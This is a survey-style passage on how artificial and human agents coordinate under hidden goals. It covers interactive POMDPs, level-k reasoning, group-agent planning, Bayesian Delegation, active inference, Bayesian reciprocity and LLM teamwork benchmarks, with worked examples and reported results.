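Two people who each expect the other to put them first will do each other's tasks, and more goodwill would not change this. If Ann and Ben cared twice as much about the total, every number in the table would double and the threshold would stay at 1/3.

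Ann needs to know p, which depends on what Ben expects. He will do his task if he thinks the probability that Ann will do hers is above 1/3, so she has to estimate how likely he thinks she is to do it. His estimate depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on without end.

Hidden goals make the regress worse. In an assistance game only the human's goal is hidden, so the robot can plan with a single posterior over that goal. When both goals are hidden, Ben can infer something about what Ann wants from her step towards the kettle, but how much he infers depends on what he believed before. To predict his next move, Ann needs a belief about his belief about her goal, and Ben likewise needs a belief about her belief about his.

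Researchers have dealt with this regress in four ways. They stop it at a fixed depth, treat the team as one agent, infer which agent is doing which job, or have both agents infer a joint goal while making their own intentions easy to infer.

### Cutting the regress off

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, put the other agent's mind into the state of the world. In their interactive POMDP, agent i is uncertain about the set

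IS_i = S × M_j

S is the set of physical states, and M_j is the set of models that might describe agent j. A model can be as simple as "j acts at random" or as detailed as a complete POMDP with j's own beliefs and preferences. Those beliefs can include models of i, which can themselves include models of j.

To update its beliefs, agent i works out how likely j was to take each action under each of its models of j. It uses those probabilities to predict how the physical world has changed. It then works out what j would have seen and revises j's beliefs in each model to match. Finally, it gives more weight to the models that fit what it has observed. The agents cannot see or alter each other's minds directly, so they influence each other only through the physical world.

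When agents' beliefs about each other's beliefs are nested endlessly, an agent can only approach the exact answer. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this limit to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, since a perfectly optimal agent would have to model another agent's model of itself. They therefore build the nesting up from level 0. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents' actions as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of its partner, a level-2 agent about level-1 models, and so on up to a chosen limit.

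Their example is a game with two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. Opening the prize door adds 10 to a player's score, opening the tiger's door subtracts 100, and listening for a growl subtracts 1. The growl correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. When two people play, the tiger is randomly placed again whenever either of them opens a door, so earlier growls no longer help locate it. A level-0 player accounts for this by assuming a fixed chance that doors open by themselves, and never updates that estimate. A level-1 player can estimate what the other player has heard and predict when they are about to open a door.

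This foresight takes a lot of computation. If an agent considers M models at each level, planning at level l means solving on the order of M^l POMDPs. With ten models and three levels, that is about a thousand POMDPs, each PSPACE-hard to solve. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) points out that the agent also cannot separate inference from planning, because to infer a partner's goal it must work out the partner's possible plans, which depend on the partner's own inferences.

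Game theorists use a simpler version called level-k reasoning. A level-0 player follows a fixed rule, and a level-k player makes the best reply to a level-(k − 1) player. For Ann and Ben, the best reply is to do your own task if your partner does theirs, and to swap if your partner swaps, so players at every level follow the level-0 rule. If Ann assumes that level-0 players do their own task and Ben assumes that they swap, both do Ann's task, and the total is 6. Reasoning at a higher level does not help them, because an error about level 0 carries through to every level above it.

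In other tasks, the depth of reasoning causes the failure. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which two players simultaneously choose A or B and score only if their choices differ. Suppose a level-0 player picks A. A level-1 player expects its partner to pick A, so it picks B. A level-2 player expects its partner to pick B, so it picks A. Two players at the same level always make the same choice and fail to score, and so do players at levels 0 and 2.

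The researchers built such players from large language models and let each see its partner's previous choice. Pairs one level apart scored 75 out of 75 points, and all other pairs scored 0. In a narrow maze where one player had to step back to let the other pass, pairs one level apart took seven to eight steps on average, while the other pairs almost always reached the 30-step limit.

Mu and colleagues' remedy is an agent that models three possible partners, at levels 0, 1 and 2, and counts how often each one correctly predicts the real partner's choice. The agent then responds as if its partner were the one that predicted best. This works when the partner's level stays fixed. But two identical agents that follow the rule strictly would make the same choice every time, because they start alike and see the same history. A second version picks among the modelled partners at random, favouring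 the better predictors, which can lead the two agents to make different choices.

An agent also sometimes cannot tell its partner's level from the partner's behaviour. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which two agents must agree on how to split q items. If a level-0 agent proposes s, a level-1 agent proposes the remaining q − s. A level-2 agent proposes q − (q − s), or s, which is the same proposal a level-0 agent makes.

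People also vary in how deeply they reason. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, asked people for their own strategies in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and for the strategies they expected from others. In this game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. A substantial share of the players fitted level 1 or level 2, and those with more experience or higher cognitive ability tended to reason at a higher level. A machine built for one depth would suit only some of these people, and it might stop suiting them after some practice.

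Some human coordination may not depend on depth of reasoning. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans* (2026) compared people's conventions in a card game with those of artificial agents trained at five levels. Levels 2 and 3 already accounted for part of what people did, and no level accounted for the rest. One explanation is that players learn rules that a community has worked out over years, and apply them without repeating the reasoning. If so, a newcomer's success would depend more on knowing the community's rules than on thinking many steps ahead.

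### Imagining the team as one agent

Ann could also stop asking what Ben will do and ask what the two of them should do. Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, modelled this with an imagined group agent that controls both players and maximizes

U_G = w U_1 + (1 − w) U_2

The weight w sets how much player 1 counts compared with player 2. The group agent faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are pairs, one for each player, and it chooses among the pairs by the softmax rule. Each player runs this calculation privately and then extracts their own part by adding up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain a given action:

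π_1(s, a_1) = Σ π_G(s, a_1, a_2)

The sum runs over the partner's actions a_2. Nobody needs a belief about anybody's beliefs, because the imagined agent has only one mind.

Players can lose coordination when they split the joint plan. In Ann and Ben's game with β = 1, the group agent assigns probability 0.853 to both doing their own tasks, 0.115 to the swap, and 0.031 to the two clashes combined. Each person's share of the plan is to do their own task with probability 0.869. But Ann and Ben then draw their actions separately, so they clash 23% of the time instead of 3%. A higher β prevents most of these clashes. At β = 4, the value Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used in their games, Ann and Ben would clash less than once in a thousand tries.

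No value of β helps the two people coordinate when two plans are equally good. If the swap were also worth 10, each person would choose at random and they would clash half the time. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe two kinds of tie and how agents can learn to break each one.

In one of their games, a player has to walk around the other. The player who waits earns 9 points and the one who walks earns 7, so with w = 0.5 the group agent does not care who walks. A different w settles the matter, but only if both players use the same one. If each thinks they deserve to be favoured, each expects the other to go around. The players therefore treat w as something to infer from their history H:

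P(w | H) ∝ P(H | w) × P(w)

A player who took the long way last time is more likely to take it again. The players' values of w converge, and the resulting norm carries over to new layouts. The norm is not necessarily fair, since a player who patiently insists on the advantage ends up with more of the points.

The other tie is like the choice facing two people circling a table, who can both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise. Either direction suits both players equally, so w makes no difference. Here the model adds a bonus to whatever joint action has worked before, which produces a convention that applies only to that layout.

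All of this assumes that each player's desires are common knowledge. The "Imagined We", the framework that Tang and colleagues use, drops that assumption for teams with a shared goal. Each member imagines a single "we" that moves everyone's body, and asks what "we" must want, given everything "we" have done:

P(g | actions so far) ∝ P(g) × ∏ P(a_1, a_2 | s, g)

Each member then carries out their own part of the plan for the inferred goal. Suppose two cooks stand in the middle of a counter, with the ingredients for soup three steps to the left and those for salad three steps to the right. Neither has a preference, so each picks a dish at random and takes a step toward it. If they step in opposite directions, the evidence cancels out and they pick again. Once both step left, the probability of soup rises to 0.982 at β = 1 for both cooks, because both saw the same steps. They agreed by luck,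 but each now has a good reason to keep going. Valuing the team's reward does not by itself give them this reason, which is why *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an “Imagined We”* compares the framework with a model that only shares rewards.

The same method could in principle cover mutual assistance if the group's goal were a pair, such as tea for Ann and toast for Ben. With ten possible goals each, there would be a hundred pairs. The greater difficulty is that Ann knows her half of the pair and Ben does not. A group agent with one mind cannot represent that difference, so the method gives Ann no reason to tell him.

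In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) modelled a human giving instructions to a robot. They treated the pair as one agent to avoid the regress, but acknowledge that it is peculiar for the human to announce a plan that both supposedly share. They defend the model as a computationally light approximation for someone watching the team, and as a plausible way for the assistant to reason about its own team.

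Both members also have to imagine the same team. If Ann imagines a team but Ben is only making his own toast, she will interpret his movements as parts of a plan he does not have, and may wait for him to do work he doesn't know she expects.

### Working out who is doing which job

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, combined a group planner with level-k reasoning in an algorithm called Bayesian Delegation. Its agents cook together in a grid-shaped kitchen. All of them know the recipe and see everything that happens, but they cannot talk. Each agent repeats these steps:

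1. It lists the possible task allocations. With two agents and two sub-tasks, such as chopping a tomato and chopping a lettuce, there are four. Two of them split the work, and two put both agents on the same vegetable.
2. It gives each allocation a starting probability. This is zero if a sub-task cannot begin yet, such as plating a salad that nobody has chopped. Otherwise, P(ta) ∝ Σ 1 / V_T(s), where ta is the allocation, the sum runs over its sub-tasks, and V_T(s) estimates how much of sub-task T remains. If V counts time steps, a sub-task that needs four more adds 1/4 and one that needs ten adds 1/10, so the prior favours quick sub-tasks.
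3. It updates these probabilities by inverse planning. The likelihood of what the agents do at each moment is P(actions | s, ta) ∝ ∏ exp(β Q_T(s, a)), with one factor for each agent. Q_T is the value of that agent's action for the sub-task that the allocation gives it.
4. It picks the allocation with the highest posterior probability.
5. It chooses a movement. If the allocation gives its partner a different sub-task, the agent predicts the partner's route with a level-0 model, in which the partner treats everyone else as standing still, and plans the best reply. If both are on the same sub-task, it simulates a planner that controls them both and carries out its own part.

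The agent recalculates the starting probabilities whenever the team finishes a sub-task or a new one becomes possible.

Suppose Ann and Ben stand in the middle of the soup-and-salad counter, this time with the tomato three steps to the left and the lettuce three steps to the right. With β = 1 and four equally likely allocations, their first steps lead to these posteriors:

| Allocation | Ann steps left, Ben right | Both step left | Ann steps left, Ben has not moved |
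|---|---|---|---|
| Ann tomato, Ben lettuce | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Ann lettuce, Ben tomato | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Both tomato | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Both lettuce | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The algorithm avoids the regress by having each agent ignore its own intention when updating its beliefs. Ann knows which vegetable she means to chop, but she updates only on what an onlooker could see, including her own movements. Ben does the same with the same evidence, so they reach nearly the same posterior and usually pick the same allocation.

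The two agents can still disagree when two allocations are almost tied. Each agent computes its own Q values with a planner that explores partly at random, so the values differ slightly. If Ann's calculation puts her on the tomato and Ben on the lettuce, while Ben's calculation does the reverse, both go for the tomato. The posterior then moves towards "both tomato". In this example the algorithm cannot distinguish a deliberate joint effort from two people who each meant to do the job alone, because both produce the same first steps.

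Picking the most likely allocation also ignores how much each outcome is worth. Suppose Ann gives a probability of 0.4 to both doing their own tasks in the original game and 0.6 to the swap. Bayesian Delegation would have her do Ben's task, which is worth 7.2 on average. Doing her own task would be worth 7.6, because a probability of 1/3 that both are doing their own tasks is enough to justify it. The algorithm also doesn't weigh the benefit of waiting for another observation, whereas a POMDP planner would.

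Another weakness, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that agents on a shared sub-task cannot tell when their own part is finished. Suppose a counter divides the kitchen, with the vegetables on Ann's side and the knife on Ben's. Ann puts the lettuce on the counter for Ben to chop. Her part is done, and she could fetch the tomato. But the sub-task, "chop the lettuce", is incomplete until Ben has chopped it, so the algorithm keeps her assigned to it for as many steps as he takes.

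Another limit, which the paper's title refers to, is that the number of possible allocations grows quickly with the number of agents. Five sub-tasks allow 25 allocations for two agents and 15,625 for six. Wang and colleagues expect larger groups to need less flexible arrangements, such as hierarchies, norms and conventions. They also note that their agents cannot resolve conflicts by talking.

Bayesian Delegation was designed for agents who share a goal, and it requires them to have the same recipe, divided into the same sub-tasks. Two people with different goals, such as making tea and making toast, could use it if they combined the steps for both into one list. But they would first have to know each other's goals, so they could not make this list while either goal was hidden.

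### Inferring a joint goal while showing one's own

Active inference is a theory of the brain in which perception and action both serve to reduce a quantity called free energy. For planning, the relevant quantity is the expected free energy of a policy π, which in its usual form is

G(π) = D_KL[Q(o | π) ‖ P(o)] + E[H(P(o | s))]

The first term measures the gap between the outcomes o that the agent predicts under the policy and the ones it prefers. The second measures how uncertain the agent would remain after its observations. Agents choose policies by a softmax rule that favours low G, so one score covers both achieving preferred outcomes and gaining information. A POMDP planner also values information, but only insofar as it improves later decisions.

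Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022), in *Interactive Inference*, applied this to two agents who must press the same button, red or blue, from opposite ends of a maze. Each can take a three-move route through a central corridor, which reveals the chosen colour only on the last move, or a five-move route around the edge, which reveals it on the first.

The agents hold beliefs about a joint goal with four possible values: both press red, both press blue, or they press different colours in either of two arrangements. When neither knows the colour, each initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to both pressing red and 0.5 to both pressing blue. They watch each other, update their beliefs, and tend to follow whoever moves first. In repeated simulations, they failed often in the early trials but hardly ever once their beliefs had settled on one colour.

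In another simulation, one agent, the leader, knows that the colour is red. Its belief is split between "both press red" and "I press red and my partner presses blue", so its uncertainty about the joint goal is uncertainty about its partner. Because of its ordinary drive to reduce uncertainty, the leader takes the long route around the edge, where its partner can see which way it is heading. Leaders usually took this route in the first five trials and switched to the short one by about the tenth, when the partner had become more certain. When the researchers removed the information term from G, leaders took the long route less often and the pairs improved more slowly.

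Legible action thus arises in Maisto and colleagues' model without a special reward for being understood, because both agents have the same list of joint goals and the same way to read them. In Fisac and colleagues' assistance game, by contrast, the human signals because a better-informed robot will give better help. Maisto and colleagues' agents take being closer to the red button as evidence for red, rather than running full inverse planning, and they receive each other's actions directly.

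The method works less well when the agents hold strong beliefs that conflict. The researchers occasionally changed one agent's mind from red to blue, and the pair then usually needed one or more trials to agree again. To leave room for such changes, they capped each agent's confidence in the colour at 70% at the start of each trial. Two leaders with opposite goals would do worse, because neither would follow the other's clear signals. The leader who wants red gives zero probability to both agents pressing blue, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero.

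*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) removes the shared model. Its agent keeps separate beliefs about its own position, the world, its partner's position, and what its partner believes about the world, so it can represent a partner who is mistaken. To plan, it predicts what the partner will do given the partner's beliefs, works out how that would change the world, and scores its own actions for each case. It then considers what both of them would see next, and repeats the process up to three steps ahead.

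Pitliya and colleagues tested this on a three-by-three grid. In one task, two agents start in opposite corners and want to swap places. Without theory of mind, both head for the centre, collide and remain stuck. When one has theory of mind, it expects the other to move to the centre, so it goes around. In the other task, both agents know of one apple. The agent with theory of mind leaves that apple to its partner and finds another elsewhere.

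In both tasks, only one agent had theory of mind, which put it one level above its partner. This is the pairing that succeeded for Mu and colleagues. If both agents had the same theory of mind, they would be on the same level, and each would make way for a partner it expected to go straight ahead. Pitliya and colleagues leave that case to future work. The number of possibilities to search also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

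The agents in these simulations cooperate, but they don't try to help each other. Each agent's score reflects only its own preferences. The agent with theory of mind gives up the known apple because it expects to lose the race for it. Adding a weight on the partner's reward, as in Ullman and colleagues' formula, would make that agent a helper. It would then need to know its partner's preferences, which the researchers gave it in advance in these simulations.

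## What simulations with artificial partners show

Simulation takes fewer resources than other tests of these models. If two simulated agents that cannot talk finish a recipe together, their algorithm was enough to coordinate them. Researchers can then remove one part of the algorithm at a time and measure how much worse the team does. Simulation cannot establish that people behave as the simulated partner does, a limit that also applied to Fisac and colleagues' cooking robots.

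### Nine kitchen tasks

In 2020, Wang and colleagues tested Bayesian Delegation, their algorithm for inferring who is doing which job, with three kitchens and three recipes. Agents could walk freely in one kitchen and had to squeeze through a narrow gap in another. In the third, a counter kept each agent in its own half. The recipes were a chopped tomato on a plate, a tomato and a lettuce, and a salad that combined the two. Each run ended when the agents delivered the food or after 100 time steps, and the researchers ran every combination 20 times.

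They compared the full algorithm with four simpler agents:

| Agent | How it differs from Bayesian Delegation | Steps, two agents | Steps, three agents | Sub-tasks finished, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | | 35.3 | 34.5 | 98% |
| Fixed beliefs | Never updates its probabilities | 37.6 | 41.3 | 95% |
| Uniform priors | Starts with all possible allocations equally likely | 50.4 | 56.8 | 94% |
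| Greedy | Picks its own quickest sub-task and ignores its partner's | 71.1 | 75.9 | 57% |
| Divide and conquer | Never puts two agents on one sub-task | 71.6 | 67.2 | 61% |

The agent with fixed beliefs performs nearly as well as the full algorithm. With two agents, removing any learning about the partner adds only 2.3 steps, while removing the informed prior adds 15.1. Both agents compute the prior from the same view of the kitchen, so two copies of the algorithm can often settle on the same allocation before either has seen the other move.

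The greedy and divide-and-conquer agents' slow times are also weak evidence that inference helps, because the divided kitchen requires passing food across the counter, and neither agent can represent that as a joint task.

Learning mattered more when the prior left several good plans open. Agents can assemble the salad in three orders, and in the divided kitchen neither can finish it alone, so they have to converge on one order. Agents with fixed beliefs often got stuck there, each holding an item the other needed for the salad. Adding a third agent also raised the value of learning, from 2.3 steps to 6.8. In the journal version, Wang and colleagues conclude that the results support the "centrality" of theory of mind. For two agents, the results support only the narrower claim that an agent needs a sensible expectation of what its partner will do, and that revising this expectation helps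 in the harder kitchens.

Self-play favours any method that relies on both agents thinking alike, so Wang and colleagues also paired different types of agent. This tests ad hoc teamwork, in which partners have not trained together or agreed on anything. Bayesian Delegation averaged 48.3 steps with the four other types, compared with 48.8 for uniform priors and 50.0 for fixed beliefs. The gap between the top two is smaller than the standard error of either. Their averages also cover different partners, because each type was averaged only over the other types. With the three partners they have in common, Bayesian Delegation averaged 52.1 steps and uniform priors 52.9.

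An agent with uniform priors has no plan at the start, but it can learn to recognize and follow its partner's plan. Two such agents need about 50 steps, while a pair with one such agent and one Bayesian Delegation agent needs 36.6. With a fixed-beliefs partner instead, the pair needs 38.0. A pair therefore seems to need one agent with a definite plan and one that can recognize it, and these can be different agents. However, all five types had the same recipes, sub-tasks and planning software, so none was as unfamiliar to its partner as a human cook would be.

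In Wang and colleagues' last test, 45 participants watched six scenes of two agents cooking and made 51 judgements each about how likely an agent was to be doing a particular job. The probabilities from Bayesian Delegation correlated with the average ratings more closely than those from any simpler agent. This is partly because the researchers had tuned β to 1.3 using these same ratings. The experiment also tested only how people interpret cooperation they are watching, not how they would behave as one of the cooks.

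### How much inference adds to good planning

Two recent assistants allow a similar comparison for agents that help someone else. In Shen, Hu and Zhang (2026), *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition*, an actor must pass through rooms with locked doors to reach one of two to six possible goals. The helper does not know the actor's goal, but it can walk through walls, carry keys and open doors. It updates its posterior over goals as the actor moves. It calculates how many steps moving each key or opening each door would save the actor under each goal, and chooses the job with the highest average saving. Moving a key saves no steps by itself, so the helper assigns each key the saving from the door that key opens. In one example, opening the right door early shortens the actor's route from 17 steps to 11.

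Across 500 layouts, the actor needed 40.0 steps alone, and the helper saved 13.7 of them. A second helper, which chose jobs in the same way but always treated all goals as equally likely, saved 10.1. Inferring the goal therefore accounts for about a quarter of the benefit. It saved only 1.1 additional steps when there were two possible goals and about 5 when there were four or five. A helper that committed permanently to its best guess after six of the actor's actions saved 9.9 steps, slightly less than the helper that never guessed. In about a third of the layouts, even the first helper did not save the actor any steps.

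In these runs the actor always followed the best plan, as the helper assumed. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that human users rarely do, so they also tested an actor that sometimes moved at random. Inferring the goal saved 3.6 more steps than treating all goals as equally likely when no moves were random, but only 1.2 more when 20% were. Their helper performed best at every level of randomness except 40%, where another helper, which commits to a goal once its probability passes a threshold, did slightly better. Random moves are also a poor model of short-sighted human planning.

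Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference*, trained an AI agent to account for its uncertainty about a simulated human's next destination when planning. The two share a maze with nine places, each of which must be visited by one of them. Each visit earns 100 points and each step loses 2. The simulated human errs by sometimes moving at random and sometimes picking its next destination at random. The agent's belief state consists of both players' positions, the places already visited, and a posterior over where the human is going next. A neural network learns from simulated play which action is best in each belief state, so the agent does not need the QMDP shortcut.

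This agent averaged 775.2 points, against 764.5 for a QMDP-style rule that used the same posterior. Lin and colleagues then told both agents the human's true destination, or gave them no information about it at all:

| Agent | Told the destination | Infers it | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on belief states | 776.1 | 775.2 | 773.4 |
| QMDP-style rule | 769.2 | 764.5 | 754.8 |

Lin and colleagues read the first two columns as evidence that inference can nearly replace direct feedback from the human. That is correct, but the trained agent does nearly as well with neither. Inferring the destination raises its score by 1.8 points, less than the penalty for a single step. The QMDP-style rule gains 9.7 points from inference, so better planning appears to have removed most of the trained agent's need to infer the destination.

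These tasks may understate the value of inference, because much of the work in them helps whatever the partner intends. Someone has to chop the lettuce and visit the ninth place, and opening one door can shorten the way to several goals. A fair test of a goal-inferring machine should include a task like the tea-and-coffee kitchen, where the wrong help sets the partner back. It should also compare the machine with one that plans equally well but doesn't infer goals. If the only comparison is with having no helper, the benefits of planning would be attributed to inference.

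### When the partner may not help back

All the partners so far can be trusted to cooperate. In mutual assistance that is uncertain, since Ann may help Ben make toast and get nothing in return. A helper with a fixed weight ρ on its partner's success would go on helping anyway. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, replaced the fixed weight with a probability. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, has the utility

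U_i = R_i + Σ R_j × B_ij

R_i is the agent's own payoff, and the sum runs over the other players j. B_ij is the probability i assigns to j having this same kind of utility function. The agent values a partner's payoff fully if it is certain that the partner is another reciprocator, and not at all if it is certain that the partner is not.

The agent learns B_ij by inverse planning. It starts with a probability of 0.5 that a new partner is a reciprocator and divides the rest among the other types in its model. In the main simulations, these are selfish players, who value only their own payoffs, and altruists, who value everyone's equally. After each action, the agent calculates how likely each type would have been to choose that action, allowing for occasional mistakes.

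A small game shows how this works. Ann and Ben take turns to either keep 1 point or give it up so that the other receives 3. A reciprocator gives if 3B is more than 1, so if B is above 1/3. Suppose that 10% of choices come out as the opposite of what the player intended. Ben then draws these conclusions about Ann:

| Ben's earlier choice | Ann's choice | Ann is a reciprocator | Ann is an altruist | Ann is selfish | A reciprocating Ben now |
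|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gives | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | Gives |
| None | Keeps | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.75 | Keeps |
| Kept | Keeps | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.32 | Gives |
| Kept | Gives | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.08 | Keeps |

Ann is probably selfish if she keeps her point at the start, but she may only be responding to Ben if he has already kept his. If Ben kept his point by mistake, he understands why Ann kept hers and gives next time. That raises her estimate of the probability that he is a reciprocator from 0.17 back to 0.5, and she gives too. Under tit-for-tat, where each player copies the partner's last move, the same mistake would make both players keep their points until another mistake broke the pattern.

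In the last row of the table, however, Ann gives even though Ben gave nothing, so he concludes that she is an altruist and stops helping her. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their agent a parochial cooperator for this reason. An AI teammate that helped regardless of how its partner behaved would also look like an altruist, so a human who reasoned like a reciprocator would have little reason to help it in return.

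To interpret Ann's choice, Ben needs to know what she believes about him. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs in the same way as Bayesian Delegation. Ben assumes that Ann believes whatever an onlooker would believe after seeing everything that he and Ann have both seen. In a group, the number of these shared histories grows only in proportion to the number of players if every interaction is private or every interaction is public. If different players see different things, the number can double with each additional player.

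The researchers wanted an agent that could cooperate in situations it had never met, so they wrote a program that generates a new game for every interaction. One player receives a random set of options, each with its own loss to that player and benefit to someone else, and can always choose to do nothing. The researchers then simulated evolution in a population of ten. In each generation, one player usually copies another's type, favoring successful types, but occasionally switches type at random.

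Selfish players won when each pair met only once or twice. With three or more meetings, reciprocators were the most common type and the population earned more in total. With nine meetings, reciprocators stayed ahead of selfish players until about 30% of actions were mistakes. Reciprocators also took over when each pair met only once, provided that players could watch enough of each other's dealings with third parties. Watching also helped reciprocators recognize altruists, because only an altruist keeps giving to someone everybody knows is selfish.

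Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also tested their agent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against strategies that researchers have refined over decades. One repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one, and another retaliates once and then forgives. These simple strategies stopped sustaining cooperation when more than 10% of moves were mistakes. Their agent sustained it at error rates two to three times as high, because it treats one bad move as weak evidence that a partner is uncooperative and forgives more readily once it has strong evidence that the partner is cooperative.

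The agent is much less tolerant of errors in what players see. If observers misperceive 7.5% of actions or more, selfish players win even when everything happens in public. This is because the onlooker device makes each player assume that the others saw the same events, so after a misperception their beliefs diverge and nobody notices. The agent also needs a complete list of the types it might meet, as earlier observers needed a complete list of goals. In each simulation, the researchers listed every type that was present.

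The largest gap between the reciprocator model and the breakfast example is that the model assumes all payoffs are public. The reciprocator has to infer whether its partner is willing to help, but it always knows what would count as help. The helpers in the grid of locked doors know that their help is wanted but have to infer the goal. Ben has both problems when he sees Ann ignore his toast. She may be selfish, or she may not know that he wants any, and the reciprocator has no way to tell these explanations apart.

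### Networks that learn about their partners

Researchers built a model of the partner into each of these agents. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) instead trained a recurrent neural network without one. The network, which carries its internal state from one step to the next as a memory, had to make soup with a partner in a simulated kitchen. They rewarded it only for the soup the pair delivered, apart from some early rewards for adding and cooking ingredients.

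The partner could prepare ingredients or serve, and its speed at each job varied from episode to episode. The network could choose the partner's job at every step. To assign jobs well, it had to learn the partner's strengths, which it could do only by working with the partner. After 15 million training steps, the researchers tested the network with partners whose speeds came from a different set of five values, two of which had also occurred in training.

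The network made more soup than a version without memory and more than one that had trained with a single partner. It also gave partners more time on the job they were faster at. The researchers tested what it had stored with linear probes, which are simple classifiers used to predict a fact from a network's internal state. At the start of an episode, the probes identified the partner's speeds no better than chance, but their accuracy rose as the network and its partner worked together.

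The most informative control was a network that trained with the same variety of partners but could not assign their jobs. The probes recovered less about partners from this network than from any other recurrent network, including the one trained with only a single partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues also found that when they made the network's own character faster, the network settled on a policy that ignored the partner's abilities. The networks seem to have learned about their partners only when that knowledge affected what they should do.

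Two further experiments made the task harder. In one, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one that had the opposite strengths. The network moved the new partner to the other job, and soup production recovered. In the other experiment, the network could see only its own square and what it was holding, and partners differed in how often they acted at random. The network delivered 9.4 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a network trained with one partner and 1.1 for a network without memory.

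This result weakens one argument for explicit Bayesian models, that an agent needs a purpose-built model of other agents to work well with strangers. It is less of a challenge to the Bayesian account itself. The network's task is a POMDP in which the hidden state is the partner's speeds. In any POMDP, the best action depends on past observations only through the posterior. Training a network to maximize reward therefore favors keeping only the parts of the posterior that affect its choices. The results of the controls roughly fit this pattern, with the mix of training partners serving as the prior. On this reading, the trained network implements Bayesian inference in another way.

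The evidence for that interpretation is incomplete. A probe can show that a network contains information without showing that the network uses it. The job assignments suggest that this network does use the stored speeds, but a firmer test would change those speeds and check whether the assignments change too. Probe accuracy also does not show whether the network revises its estimates as quickly as Bayes' rule would. Finally, the network learned about its partner's skills but never had to infer what the partner was trying to do, because it had chosen the partner's job itself.

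Bayesian Delegation needs its designers to supply a recipe, a list of sub-tasks and a planner, but it needs no practice. In Wang and colleagues' kitchens, standard deep reinforcement learning never learned a full recipe with the available computing power. A trained network needs no such list, but it depends on the range of partners it has practised with. Agents trained only in self-play have had no such range, and they often do badly with people. Mon-Williams and colleagues used only artificial partners, so it is unknown whether the range was wide enough for a human partner.

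### Acting on what a partner knows

Many language models can answer questions about what a character in a story believes. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can use this ability while working in a team. Its 300 tasks take place in a simulated house, and most involve three agents. Each agent has private information, cannot enter some of the rooms, and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might know which cabinet a picture frame belongs in, while only another can fetch the frame.

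To separate teamwork from other skills, the researchers used a conventional planning program to check that some sequence of moves and messages would solve each task. They also ran each task with all the private information revealed to everyone, and discarded any that the agents still failed. They then scored whether the team achieved the physical goal and whether agents could say, when asked at the end, what a teammate knew.

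In May 2026, Juneja and colleagues reported that none of the seven models they tested solved any hard task on all three attempts. The models succeeded on 3% to 8% of single attempts, although on average they correctly answered 45% of the questions about what their teammates knew. The researchers conclude that models can often report what a partner knows but cannot reliably act on it.

Results on the standard tasks are more mixed. Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% of its attempts and answered 27.5% of the questions, and Gemini-Pro also did better at acting than at reporting. Only two of the seven models, o3 and GPT-5.4-mini, showed a clear gap in the direction the researchers describe. Part of the gap on the hard tasks comes from how they were made. A program wrote new tasks from examples, and leading models had failed 90% of the examples used for the hard tasks, compared with 80% for the standard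 tasks. This process favors tasks that are hard to carry out, whether or not the questions about them are hard to answer. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

The researchers traced 37 of the 40 failures they examined to poor coordination of who knew what. In one, the only agent that knew which cabinet the frame belonged in worked on other jobs for 15 turns before telling anyone. By then, a teammate had guessed the location, and a third agent had put the frame in the wrong place and had no messages left. In a second, an agent opened a fridge and never told the teammates who needed to know. Another agent twice asked a partner to put a bowl in a kitchen the partner could not enter.

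Models also failed often on tasks that required little or no reasoning about what one teammate knows of another's knowledge, so these nested beliefs were not the main obstacle. The agents did not routinely work out what a partner would do without a given fact, or whether a message was worth sending now. A POMDP planner with a model of its partner's beliefs would calculate both. Juneja and colleagues did not test such a planner as a team member, so their results don't show whether it could handle a whole house, several partners and messages in ordinary language.

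## Experiments on people helping people

A Bayesian model can accurately predict how people judge help they watch but fail to predict how people give it. Onlookers lose nothing by guessing wrong and don't have to decide when to step in, whereas helpers must act on partial evidence and spend time or effort. Experiments on judging help therefore mainly test inverse planning, while experiments on giving help also test how people weigh evidence, effort and their partner's interests.

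### How onlookers recognize help

Ullman and colleagues tested their model on 20 adults, who watched a large agent and a small one move around a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The small agent's goal was to reach one of the two plants, and about 40% of its moves failed. The large agent's moves never failed, and it could push the small agent or a boulder. Its goal was to reach the flower, reach the tree, help the small agent or hinder it. The researchers cut off each of 24 scenes at four points, which made 96 clips. After each clip, participants chose which of the four goals the large agent had and rated their confidence.

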